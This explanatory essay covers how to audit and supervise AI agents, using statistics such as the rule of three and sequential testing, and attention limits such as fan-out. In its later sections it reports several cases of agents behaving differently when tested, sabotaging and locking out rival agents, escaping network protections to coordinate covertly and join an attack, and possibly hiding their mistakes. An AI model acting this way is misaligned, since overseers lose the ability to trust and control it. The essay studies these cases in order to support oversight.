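Picking more cases from risky groups finds more mistakes for the same effort. Suppose 40 of the day's 1,000 cases involve customers with two open orders, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. A random sample of 30 would contain 0.4 mistakes on average. If the clerk takes 15 cases from each group, the average rises to 1.65, about four times as many. The clerk could also group cases by refund size, since a mistake on a $400 order costs ten times as much as one on a $40 order.

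A sample like this overstates the agent's overall error rate unless the results are weighted. Over 20 days, the clerk would check 300 cases from each group and find about 30 mistakes among customers with two orders and three among the rest. That is 33 mistakes in 600 checks, or 5.5%, but customers with two orders make up half the sample and only 4% of the work. Weighting each group's error rate by its real share of the work gives 4% × 10% + 96% × 1%, or about 1.4%, roughly a quarter of the unweighted figure.

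The estimate will also be too low if the clerk misses mistakes. If the clerk catches only 70% of made-up errors slipped into the sample, the true rate is closer to 1.9%.

The clerk should still choose some cases at random. The clerk identifies risky groups from past experience, but a random sample can reveal a fault nobody expected, such as the agent misreading prices in a foreign currency. After finding one such case, the clerk can find the others more efficiently by checking every order in that currency than by doing more random checks.

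## Loosening and tightening supervision on the evidence

A clerk who checks a random sample of the agent's refunds learns roughly how often it is wrong, and the shop can use those checks to decide which refunds still need approval. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages of autonomy, from an agent that only makes recommendations to one that works alone within set rules. They argue that an agent should advance only when it has shown that it is reliable. Their example is an agent that answers customers' email, though they haven't tested the scheme on a real one. The principle doesn't specify how many good runs are enough.

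*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that applies the principle to each class of action. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without asking, but they need approval for every job they submit. Before letting an agent resubmit a repaired job by itself, the developers want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. They plan to gather it from recorded failures and user feedback.

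### How to take one step

Suppose the refund agent can pay up to $50 without asking, and the manager is considering raising the limit to $100. About 40 of the shop's 1,000 daily cases fall between the two amounts.

1. **Define the task type.** Here it is refunds of $50 to $100, to the original card, for damaged items that customers report through the returns form. Good results on these refunds say little about lost parcels or wholesale orders.
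2. **Set the tolerable error rate and the worst loss.** Under the shop's cost rule, a prompt is worth its price when the error rate is above *c* ÷ (*L* × *d*). With a $2 prompt, a $100 loss and a clerk who catches 90% of errors, that is about 2.2%. The worst loss on one refund is $100, and the spending cap of $2,000 per half hour limits the loss from many.
3. **Collect checked runs.** The agent proposes each refund and a person decides, an arrangement that *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calls shadow mode. A wrong proposal counts as an error even if the clerk stops it, because nobody will be there to stop it later.
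4. **Widen permission by one step.** The manager raises the limit to $100 and changes nothing else. If errors then increase, there is only one recent change to investigate.
5. **Keep auditing a random sample.** The agent's work can get worse after the step, and without approval prompts the audit may be the only way to notice.
6. **Decide in advance what reverses the step.** The manager should write this down before collecting any runs. After weeks of good results, it is tempting to explain away an error.

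For the last step, the shop's list might look like this:

| What happens | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The audit finds too many errors, by the test described below | Requires approval for these refunds again |
| One refund goes to the wrong card | Stops the agent, because a control that should have made this impossible has failed |
| Clerks catch fewer than half of the made-up errors in their sample | Grants no new permissions until checking improves |
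| The model, a tool, the task or the group of customers changes | Returns to approval and starts a new record |

A single serious failure should count against an agent even if its average performance is good. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard record of evidence for agents in banking, with minimum results set before testing begins. An agent that fails a safety minimum would not qualify, however well it did overall on its tasks.

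The shop should also be quicker to tighten supervision than to loosen it. If it restores approval unnecessarily, it pays $80 a day for 40 prompts. If it leaves a badly broken agent alone, it could lose up to $4,000 a day on the same 40 refunds.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the clerk checks *n* runs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The equation (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05 therefore becomes

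***p* ≈ 3/*n*.**

After 300 runs without an error, the manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. After 30, the manager can only be that confident that it is below about 10%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is safe. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

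Greater confidence takes more runs. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) calculates that an audit of AI research agents needs 459 clean runs to show with 99% confidence that an event occurs in at most 1% of runs. It also calculates that an audit of 96 runs has a 38% chance of missing an event that occurs in 1% of runs.

These figures assume that the clerk notices every error. If the clerk catches only a share *d*, a run produces a recorded error with probability *p* × *d*. Replacing *p* with *p* × *d* in the derivation gives

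***p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*).**

| Share of errors the clerk catches | Upper bound after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 333 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 429 |
| 14% | 7.1% | 2,143 |

In the last row, the clerk's detection rate is roughly that of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. With this clerk, 300 clean runs show only that the error rate is below about 7%, a bound far too high for the shop's purpose. Improving the checks takes much less work than collecting another 1,800 runs.

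Public health researchers make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to show that a disease has become rare. The formula in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* also allows for false positives, which make a disease look more common than it is. In the shop, a second clerk can confirm each reported error before it counts against the agent.

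The shop can estimate *d* from the made-up errors in the clerk's sample. If the clerk catches 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be as low as 49%. Using that lower figure raises the bound after 300 clean runs from 1.4% to 2%.

The made-up errors must also be as hard to spot as the real ones that get past the automated reviewer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures a second check by the share of the first check's missed faults that it catches. In its model, an auditor from the same family as the agent it audits catches no more than 5.9% of the missed faults of any kind. That figure follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. If it were right, 300 clean reports from such an auditor would still be consistent with an error rate of about 17%.

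This reasoning also assumes that the cases are independent, and in real runs they often aren't. If 100 of the 300 complaints concern the same faulty batch of kettles, the agent has faced one problem 100 times. If the record contains no orders in foreign currency, the agent could get every such order wrong and the manager couldn't tell from the record. The manager should spread the checks over several weeks and look at which kinds of cases they include.

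A record with a few errors can still give a useful upper bound on the error rate, about 1.6% for one error in 300 runs and 2.1% for two. The manager can also allow for errors in advance, as veterinary researchers do when they test herds for disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes choosing a sample size together with the number of positive tests that would still support the claim. To show an error rate below 1%, the shop could plan for 300 runs with no errors, about 475 with at most one, or about 630 with at most two.

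The manager has to choose one of these plans before seeing any results. Suppose the plan is to check 300 runs, but the clerk finds an error and the manager extends the check to 475. The agent then has two chances to pass, and the risk of approving a bad agent is higher than 5%.

### Checking until the answer is clear

A rule that requires 300 clean runs also rejects many good agents. An agent that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong, well within the shop's tolerance, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without an error.

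A sequential test deals with both problems, because it lets the clerk check the results after every run and stop as soon as they are clear enough. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the classic version. The supervisor names an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one. After each run, the test compares how likely the results so far would be at each rate.

Suppose the shop is happy with an error rate of 0.5% and wants approval prompts back at 2%, just under the 2.2% at which they pay for themselves. It accepts a 5% risk of tightening supervision on an agent with the lower rate, and a 5% risk of loosening it for one with the higher rate. The test keeps a score that starts at zero:

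- A clean run is slightly more likely from the better agent, so it adds ln(0.995 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.0152.
- An error is four times as likely from the worse agent, so it subtracts ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005), or about 1.386.
- The shop loosens supervision when the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.944, and tightens it when the score falls to −2.944.

Without any errors, the score reaches the upper limit after 2.944 ÷ 0.0152, or about 194 clean runs. Each error adds about 91 clean runs to the number needed, because 1.386 ÷ 0.0152 is about 91. The clerk doesn't need logarithms to apply the test, since a short table is enough:

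| Errors so far | Loosen when clean runs reach | Tighten if clean runs are no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 286 | – |
| 2 | 377 | – |
| 3 | 468 | 79 |
| 4 | 559 | 171 |

If the clerk checks 30 refunds a day, an agent that makes no errors can get the higher limit in a week. If the clerk finds a third error within the first 82 runs, the shop keeps the approval prompts and investigates. If the results don't yet support either decision, the clerk keeps checking.

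An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would need about 324 runs on average to reach a decision, and would pass about 95% of the time. An agent with a 2% error rate would need about 206 runs on average. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents and compares it with a test of fixed size. To tell whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, the fixed-size test needs about 109 trials. The sequential test needs about 52 on average if the rate is still 90%, and about 34 if it has fallen to 80%.

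An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong falls between the test's two rates, the one the shop wants and the one it considers unacceptable, and would pass somewhat more than half the time. The manager should therefore set the unacceptable rate at a level where loosening supervision would lose the shop money, as in this example.

The two risks can differ. If the manager accepts a 20% risk of wrongly tightening supervision on a good agent, the prompts come back after two errors in the first 81 runs. That may be sensible, because unnecessary prompts are only a minor inconvenience to the shop.

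Poor checking lengthens this test too. A clerk who catches 70% of errors will see error rates of 0.35% and 1.4% instead of 0.5% and 2%, so the test takes 278 clean runs. For a clerk who catches 14%, it takes about 1,400. A manager who ignores this and loosens supervision after 194 runs will approve many agents that should have failed.

The manager could use a simpler rule that looks stricter but is much weaker, which is to wait for 194 clean runs in a row and restart the count after each error. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong will have such a streak by luck after about 2,500 runs on average. At 30 checks a day, it would get the higher limit in less than three months without having improved. Wald's test prevents this by keeping earlier errors in the score.

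After loosening supervision, the clerk can restart the test from zero using the audit sample, and repeat it each time the agent passes. A good agent will occasionally fail a round by chance. With a 5% risk per round and an average of 324 runs per round, this should happen about once in 6,500 audited runs, or once every seven months at 30 checks a day. After failing, the agent can earn the permission back.

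### When a record stops counting

A clean record is evidence about a particular agent doing particular work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which covers how to decide when a language model has been tested for long enough, warns that the results may mislead if the model changes during the test or if the testers choose new cases based on earlier ones. The results may also mislead if the agent or its work changes after the test.

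A new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. Hsu and colleagues tie their evidence to an exact combination of model version, software, tools, credentials and responsible owner. A change to the model or its software that could affect tested behavior ordinarily invalidates the evidence.

**A new tool** can do the same. If the refund agent gets a tool for issuing store credit, it faces a choice it never had during the test. Existing tools can also change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that companies move databases, change data formats and update software after deployment, while most tests keep the environment fixed.

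**A new task type or user group** brings cases that the sample didn't include. Wholesale customers may order 50 kettles at a time and report that six are broken, which never comes up with household orders.

The calculation doesn't apply to **hostile input**, because an attacker searches for a message that tricks the agent. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets the agent to pay a false claim. An ordinary customer will almost never use it. An attacker who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it.

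**Different behavior under test** is the hardest problem to detect. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent often treated real targets as part of a simulation, so an agent's beliefs about its situation can affect its behavior. The shop can compare announced tests with a random sample of real work. Suppose the clerk makes no errors in 300 test cases and six in 300 real ones. If the true error rates were the same, the chance of all six falling among the real cases would be about 1.6%. The manager should then disregard the test results and look for the difference the agent is responding to.

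Changes outside the agent can also make its record worthless without leaving any sign in it. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that tests a rule for granting doctors temporary permission to export patient records and finds no violations. But a separate program keeps some permissions active for too long, and a later change sends more patients' records through them. A hospital without those two faults would get the same test results, so no analysis of them can tell the safe hospital from the harmful one. The supervisor has to examine the other systems that the agent's actions pass through.

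Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that cancel the evidence, changes that call for a partial retest and changes that don't affect it. For example, if the shop rewrites the apology in its emails, the clerk can check a few emails and leave the refund record as it is. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that the evidence could expire automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it. That would protect the shop from changes that nobody reported, such as an unannounced update by a supplier.

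When the shop switches to a new model, it can replay old complaints with payments switched off. Replaying 300 cases takes hours instead of days and may reveal an obvious fault. The clerk should still check new cases before restoring the higher limit, because the old ones can't include problems that have arisen since. If the shop changes models every two months and needs a week of checks each time, the agent will spend about an eighth of the year under tighter supervision, which is a good reason not to adopt every update.

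### Disasters that a record can't rule out

Sampling works for errors that are fairly common and not too harmful. It can't establish that a disaster is rare enough to ignore. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 runs. There is a 97% chance that checking 300 runs would turn up no such mistake, but a business with 1,000 cases a day should expect one about every ten days.

The clerk would need 300,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. At 30 checks a day, that would take more than 27 years, and the model would change well before then.

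The shop has more evidence about disasters that nobody could miss, such as an emptied bank account, because every run counts, whether or not the clerk checks it. But by the rule of three, *T* days without a disaster show only that disasters happen less often than about once every *T*/3 days. After a year without one, the shop still can't rule out a disaster every four months.

*Review of state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that proving a population free of a disease would require a perfect test of every individual. An agent's supervisor is in a worse position because most of the runs that matter haven't happened yet.

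When a disaster would take an agent several steps, a tester can check each step separately. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such tests show when every attempt fails. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each step of a dangerous four-step task, and the tester wants to claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The tests support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

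The calculation assumes that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, and the tests can't confirm this. It still suggests a useful precaution, which is to cancel recent account changes whenever the shop blocks a suspicious refund. A fraudster who had persuaded the refund agent to add a new address to a customer's account would then have to start again.

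The shop can't measure how likely the largest losses are, so it has to limit the damage. A $2,000 spending cap works whether the agent fails once a month or once in a century. A payment key that can't send money to new accounts doesn't depend on the agent's track record either. The manager can relax approval for $100 refunds after a few hundred clean runs, but no realistic number of them would justify removing the cap.

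### Three positions on how much autonomy to allow

Cheng and colleagues, like the developers of PegasusAI Studio, hold that agents should earn autonomy by showing they are reliable. The arithmetic supports this view when the work is frequent and easy to check and each mistake causes limited loss. The refund agent can collect enough evidence for one increase in autonomy within a week or two.

Evidence accumulates slowly for rare tasks. If the shop pays ten suppliers a month, it needs two and a half years to collect 300 payments, and it will probably have replaced the model several times by then. The agent could be excellent at paying suppliers and still never build a long enough record to do it alone. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng et al., 2026) says that people should reduce oversight only on "measurable improvements, not assumption." For supplier payments, that means keeping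 a person involved indefinitely or limiting the possible loss to an amount the shop could afford if it wrongly assumed the agent was reliable.

Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang." METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Yet in Anthropic's usage data, 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes or less. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's measures how difficult a task is for a person and Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran.

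The comparison is also weak evidence for reducing supervision. A 50% success rate on hard tasks doesn't show whether the agent fails in less than 2% of easy ones, which is what the shop needs to know. Newer models are much more capable, and many shops may well be supervising them too closely, but a supervisor can find that out only by measuring the agent's error rate on the shop's own work.

Anthropic has a stronger case when it argues against laws that would require people to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Suppose the shop had to approve all 1,000 of its daily cases at $2 each, and the agent got 1% of them wrong at an average loss of $40. The approvals would cost $2,000 a day, but would save only $56 if the clerk caught 14% of the errors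 and $360 if the clerk caught 90%.

The result reverses for a $50,000 payment, where a $2 prompt is worth its cost even with a careless clerk. The calculation is therefore an argument against requiring approval for every action, but not against requiring it for a short list of dangerous ones. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, so its preferred standard deserves the same scrutiny. Being able to intervene is worth little if the person watching misses most errors. A regulator could ask companies to measure how many planted errors their supervisors catch, which would test the standard without prescribing a particular method.

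In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the most restrictive position. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. After reviewing products and research, they conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error.

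A clean record is limited evidence for loosening supervision. An agent that can write itself new tools can change the task its record describes, so the record may stop applying at any moment. Sampling can't rule out the worst outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues note that people trust a mostly correct system too readily, so a long clean record could lead the clerk to catch a smaller share of errors just as the manager starts to rely on that record.

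However, the paper's argument doesn't show that the refund agent needs a person to approve its payments. Even if the agent handled every case alone, it could use only the tools and payment key that the shop gave it, so it wouldn't be fully autonomous under the paper's definition. Coding agents are harder to classify. The paper's table of autonomy levels puts any model that creates and runs new code in the top category, which would include many ordinary coding agents today. The narrower definition refers to constraints set in advance, so it would exclude an agent that can run any code inside a sandbox it can't leave.

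The narrower definition is more useful to a supervisor, because it depends on whether the agent can get past its limits. Mitchell and colleagues report that people who favor full autonomy hope very capable systems could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and bring large economic gains. Those benefits might justify giving an agent broad freedom within firm limits. But to justify removing the limits, someone would need evidence about rare disasters that no practical number of clean runs can provide.

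## Supervising many agents with limited attention

An agent that has earned broad permissions still occasionally needs a person to answer a question, approve a large payment or check a result. The less often it needs one, the more tempting it is to run several agents at once. The supervisor then has to divide a fixed amount of attention among them, and with enough agents, each gets too little.

### How many agents one person can run

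In the early 2000s, researchers who studied teams of robots gave this limit a name, fan-out, meaning the number of robots one person can operate at once. A robot can cross a field by itself for a while, but sooner or later it meets an obstacle and its operator has to guide it around. The estimate needs only two quantities:

**fan-out ≈ (time alone ÷ attention needed) + 1**

The shop's manager might have one agent comparing suppliers, another rewriting product pages and others working through old complaints. If each works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the manager can supervise five agents, because while one works there is time to attend to four others (12 ÷ 3 = 4).

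By this formula, fan-out rises to nine if agents work alone for twice as long or if the manager checks them in half the time. But checking faster can mean checking less well. A manager who answers every request in ten seconds has a fan-out of 73 and will probably miss most mistakes. The attention time in the formula should therefore be the time a careful check takes.

It is harder to estimate how long an agent can be left alone than how long a robot can. A robot stuck against a wall obviously needs help, but an agent that has picked the wrong order keeps going. The manager should base this estimate on the longest time the agent can safely run without a check, which may be much shorter than the time before it asks for one.

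### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that the agents take turns. In practice, two often need the manager at the same moment and one has to wait. The table below comes from a standard queueing model, in which the working time and the attention needed vary randomly (exponentially) around averages of 12 and 3 minutes:

| Agents | Average wait for the manager | Agents working at any moment | Share of time the manager is busy |
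|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 min | 2.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 3.7 min | 3.2 | 80% |
| 8 | 9.8 min | 3.9 | 97% |
| 10 | 15.2 min | 4.0 | 99% |

If five agents took perfect turns, four would be working at any moment and none would wait for the manager. With random timing, an average of only 3.2 are working. Going from five agents to ten adds less than one working agent and quadruples the wait. The average can't exceed four with any number of agents, because each agent needs three minutes of the manager's attention for every 12 minutes of work. With ten agents, the manager also has no time left to notice a problem that no agent has raised.

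Switching between agents also takes attention. A manager who turns from the supplier search to the complaints has to remember what the second agent was asked to do, how far it has got and what it has already promised customers. If that takes one minute each time, each request takes four minutes instead of three, and the fan-out falls from five to four. If it takes three minutes, the fan-out falls to three. A short summary at the top of each request helps the manager remember faster.

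### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic's staff have already reached this limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Agents had overtaken people only in March, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

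The ratio depends on how the researchers counted hours. 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers included only sessions employees started themselves, added the hours of any other agents those sessions launched, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed every employee works 40 hours a week. An agent hour can include time spent running tools, so six agent hours are not the work of six people.

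Even non-technical employees would need about half their work week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly figures by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
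| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The engineers couldn't read all of this text even if they read for all 168 hours of the week, so oversight can't rely on someone reading everything. Much of the text probably doesn't need a reader, and a supervisor can check a sample of the results instead.

Employees have responded by spending more of their time managing agents, which the study calls meta-work. This includes writing instructions for groups of agents, building dashboards to monitor them and having one agent review another's output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and its share was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. These figures are rough because the researchers had a model classify one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, and they measure sessions rather than working hours. Still, any time spent managing an agent has to be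 subtracted from the time it saves.

Some employees use an agent to sort the requests from their other agents. An engineer in the study, quoted by Hochstein, explained the need for sorting by comparing the agents to children, one of whom announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with the same alarm as another who is bleeding. In the shop, ordinary software could rank requests by the money at stake and the harm a delay would cause, regardless of how urgent they sound. A question about a payment that leaves in ten minutes would then come before one about the wording of a product page.

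Spreading attention this thinly doesn't seem to have made the code worse. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person committed in the same month and folder. According to 박정환, developers later deleted or reverted both kinds at similar rates. The comparison is well designed, but people revert a fault only after someone finds it, and nobody has time to read 424 hours of output a week. Anthropic also released only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

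### What idle time does and does not show

Agents in these sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. The study concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck, and the queueing table supports this. If a manager ran 20 agents on 12-minute tasks and took 3 minutes to check each task, only four agents would be working at any moment and each would be idle 80% of the time, so adding another agent would not get more work done.

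But a single agent could be idle for just as long. It might work for three minutes and then wait 12 while an engineer tests the result, thinks about the next step or gets a coffee. Either an overwhelmed supervisor or a careful one could produce the 80% figure, and it doesn't show that people should answer faster. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little and does no harm while it waits. If the shop set a target for reducing idle time, its clerks could meet it by approving everything immediately.

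Agents also wait when no person is involved. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed one night in which a manager agent directed other agents, approved their plans and merged their work as they built 11 features for a phone app. Over 14.6 hours, the model was working only 26% of the time. The rest went to activities such as running tests, building the app and waiting for the next message. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. This was one developer's project, and an agent sorted the time into categories, with an expected error of about 10%. A supervisor whose agents seem slow should still find out what they are waiting for before blaming people for the delay.

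### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem involved far more agents than the fan-out formula would allow. One researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days to produce the machine-checked proof that the company published in September 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher to steer them.

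The agents needed a shared record of the work. Early attempts at the first proof had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. The Prove2Me platform solved this by linking each statement to the smaller ones it had been split into, so that any agent could see which pieces were ready to prove. For the repeat, Anthropic used an ordinary database, where agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged what they had finished. One agent led the team and divided the work among 999 helpers. The helpers submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where a program checked them.

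Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach the model, the database and the repository only through a gateway. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions offline. These safeguards can make up for one another's failures. If the classifier wrongly allows a command, the sandbox limits the damage, and the monitor may notice a pattern in commands that look harmless individually.

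Nobody could have reviewed the work by reading it. The team wrote about two billion tokens, a third as many as the first project. At the reading speed in the workforce study, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Because Lean, the proof checker, checked the proof, a person had to confirm only that the final statement was Fermat's theorem and that the proof didn't rest on unproved assumptions, which Lean can list. Lean doesn't check how an agent behaves while it looks for a proof, so the project still needed the sandboxes and the monitoring.

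Anthropic also helped the agents a great deal by giving them 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first project. Martin calls this work a toy experiment. It shows that a very large team of agents can work with little supervision once people have decided exactly what counts as a correct result and a program can check for it.

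The refund agent's goal is different because no program can decide whether a refund is fair. The shop can still use a shared record and require every agent to claim a complaint before working on it, so that two agents don't both refund the same kettle.

### What goes wrong between agents

Groups of agents can fail even when each agent is working sensibly on its own task. In one experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three agents running the same Claude model each had to move a program to a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Only one version could run at a time, and none of the agents had information about the others.

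*三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (新智元, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which each agent assumed that someone was sabotaging its work. The agents wrote scripts to shut down their rivals' programs, and some locked the others out of the system. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which the agents cleaned up, apologized and asked a person to settle the matter.

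A supervisor who reviewed only one of these agents would have seen it repairing a service that kept breaking. The problem was the combination of instructions. The shop could create a similar conflict if it told one agent to reduce refunds and another to improve customer ratings, and gave both access to the same complaints. Before starting a new agent, the manager should check which other agents can change the same things and decide whose instructions take priority.

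The same study also found a task that suited groups. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) reports that a coordinated group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The group also produced about four times as much output and searched more widely, so it wasn't 12 times as efficient. Within the same parts of the code, both approaches used about the same resources per flaw. As in the Fermat project, agents can divide the work and someone can verify each result separately.

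Groups did worse when the facts needed for a decision were scattered among their members. Even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. Agents built on the same model also tended to make the same choices, so a supervisor shouldn't treat agreement among five copies as five independent opinions. In a simulated market, such agents kept prices high by following one another's public signals, without communicating directly.

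Agents in a team also leave safety to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety problems in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's job. More capable models didn't consistently close the gap. Having agents criticize each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help either. Making a single agent responsible for the safety of the whole system did reliably help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety requirements.

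In a simulated lending exercise, a team of AI agents earned more than a single agent by showing much less concern for borrowers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports that a single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from zero to one, while a team running the same model scored 0.8 and 0.35. Some agents with narrow duties, such as making financial projections, neglected the wider goal. The gap was smaller with Opus 4.5 on a set of consulting tasks. A simulation also doesn't show how often agent teams at real companies behave this way.

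The agents on a team may also serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of people who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them. The remedy depended on the setting. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with group orders.

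The most serious case involved real systems. According to EconoTimes, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests used an unauthorized message board in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in six days, and roughly 700 agents took part in a later attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had got around protections meant to keep them off the internet. The investigators call these findings preliminary. Like the Fermat team, these agents coordinated through a shared record, but nobody had approved it. A supervisor of many agents should know every channel the agents can use to communicate, and should look for new ones.

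### How supervision can wear away skill

A person needs to know the work well to notice any of these failures. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because overseeing agents gradually erodes that knowledge. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to step in when it fails. But people keep their skills and their sense of the situation by doing routine work, so better automation leaves them less prepared to step in.

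The shop's clerk would lose practice in this way as the agent improved. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a clerk who checks 30 a day sees about three errors in a five-day week. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are wrong, the clerk sees about one every 33 working days. By then the clerk may have forgotten what a bad refund looks like, and the remaining errors are probably subtle.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in several fields that links long use of automation or AI to weaker skills, less critical thinking and poorer vigilance. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost a skill. Their evidence on coding agents comes mostly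 from interviews and people's own accounts.

In an earlier survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, described in *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*, some also feared losing the skills needed to write and check code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These fears are a good reason to measure the loss, but they don't show how large it is. Nobody in this literature has yet followed agent supervisors for a year and tested how many errors they catch at the start and at the end.

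Two further parts of the argument are conjecture. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, new models trained on those approvals could learn to produce smooth text that discourages scrutiny, which would make the supervisors even less careful. An agent could also learn which kinds of failure people tend to overlook and hide its mistakes there. Both are plausible, and researchers have caught agents concealing failures. But Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, and they don't show that either process has happened in a deployed agent.

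They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

The problem may be worse for people who never had the skill. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment, which people usually acquire by doing the kind of work that agents have taken over. Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. A company can supervise agents for years with experts it trained before it had agents, and notice the shortage only when those experts leave.

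### Four remedies, and how to test them

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, drawn mostly from research on other kinds of automation. They do not test these remedies on people who supervise agents, so the case for each depends on how well it fits the problem.

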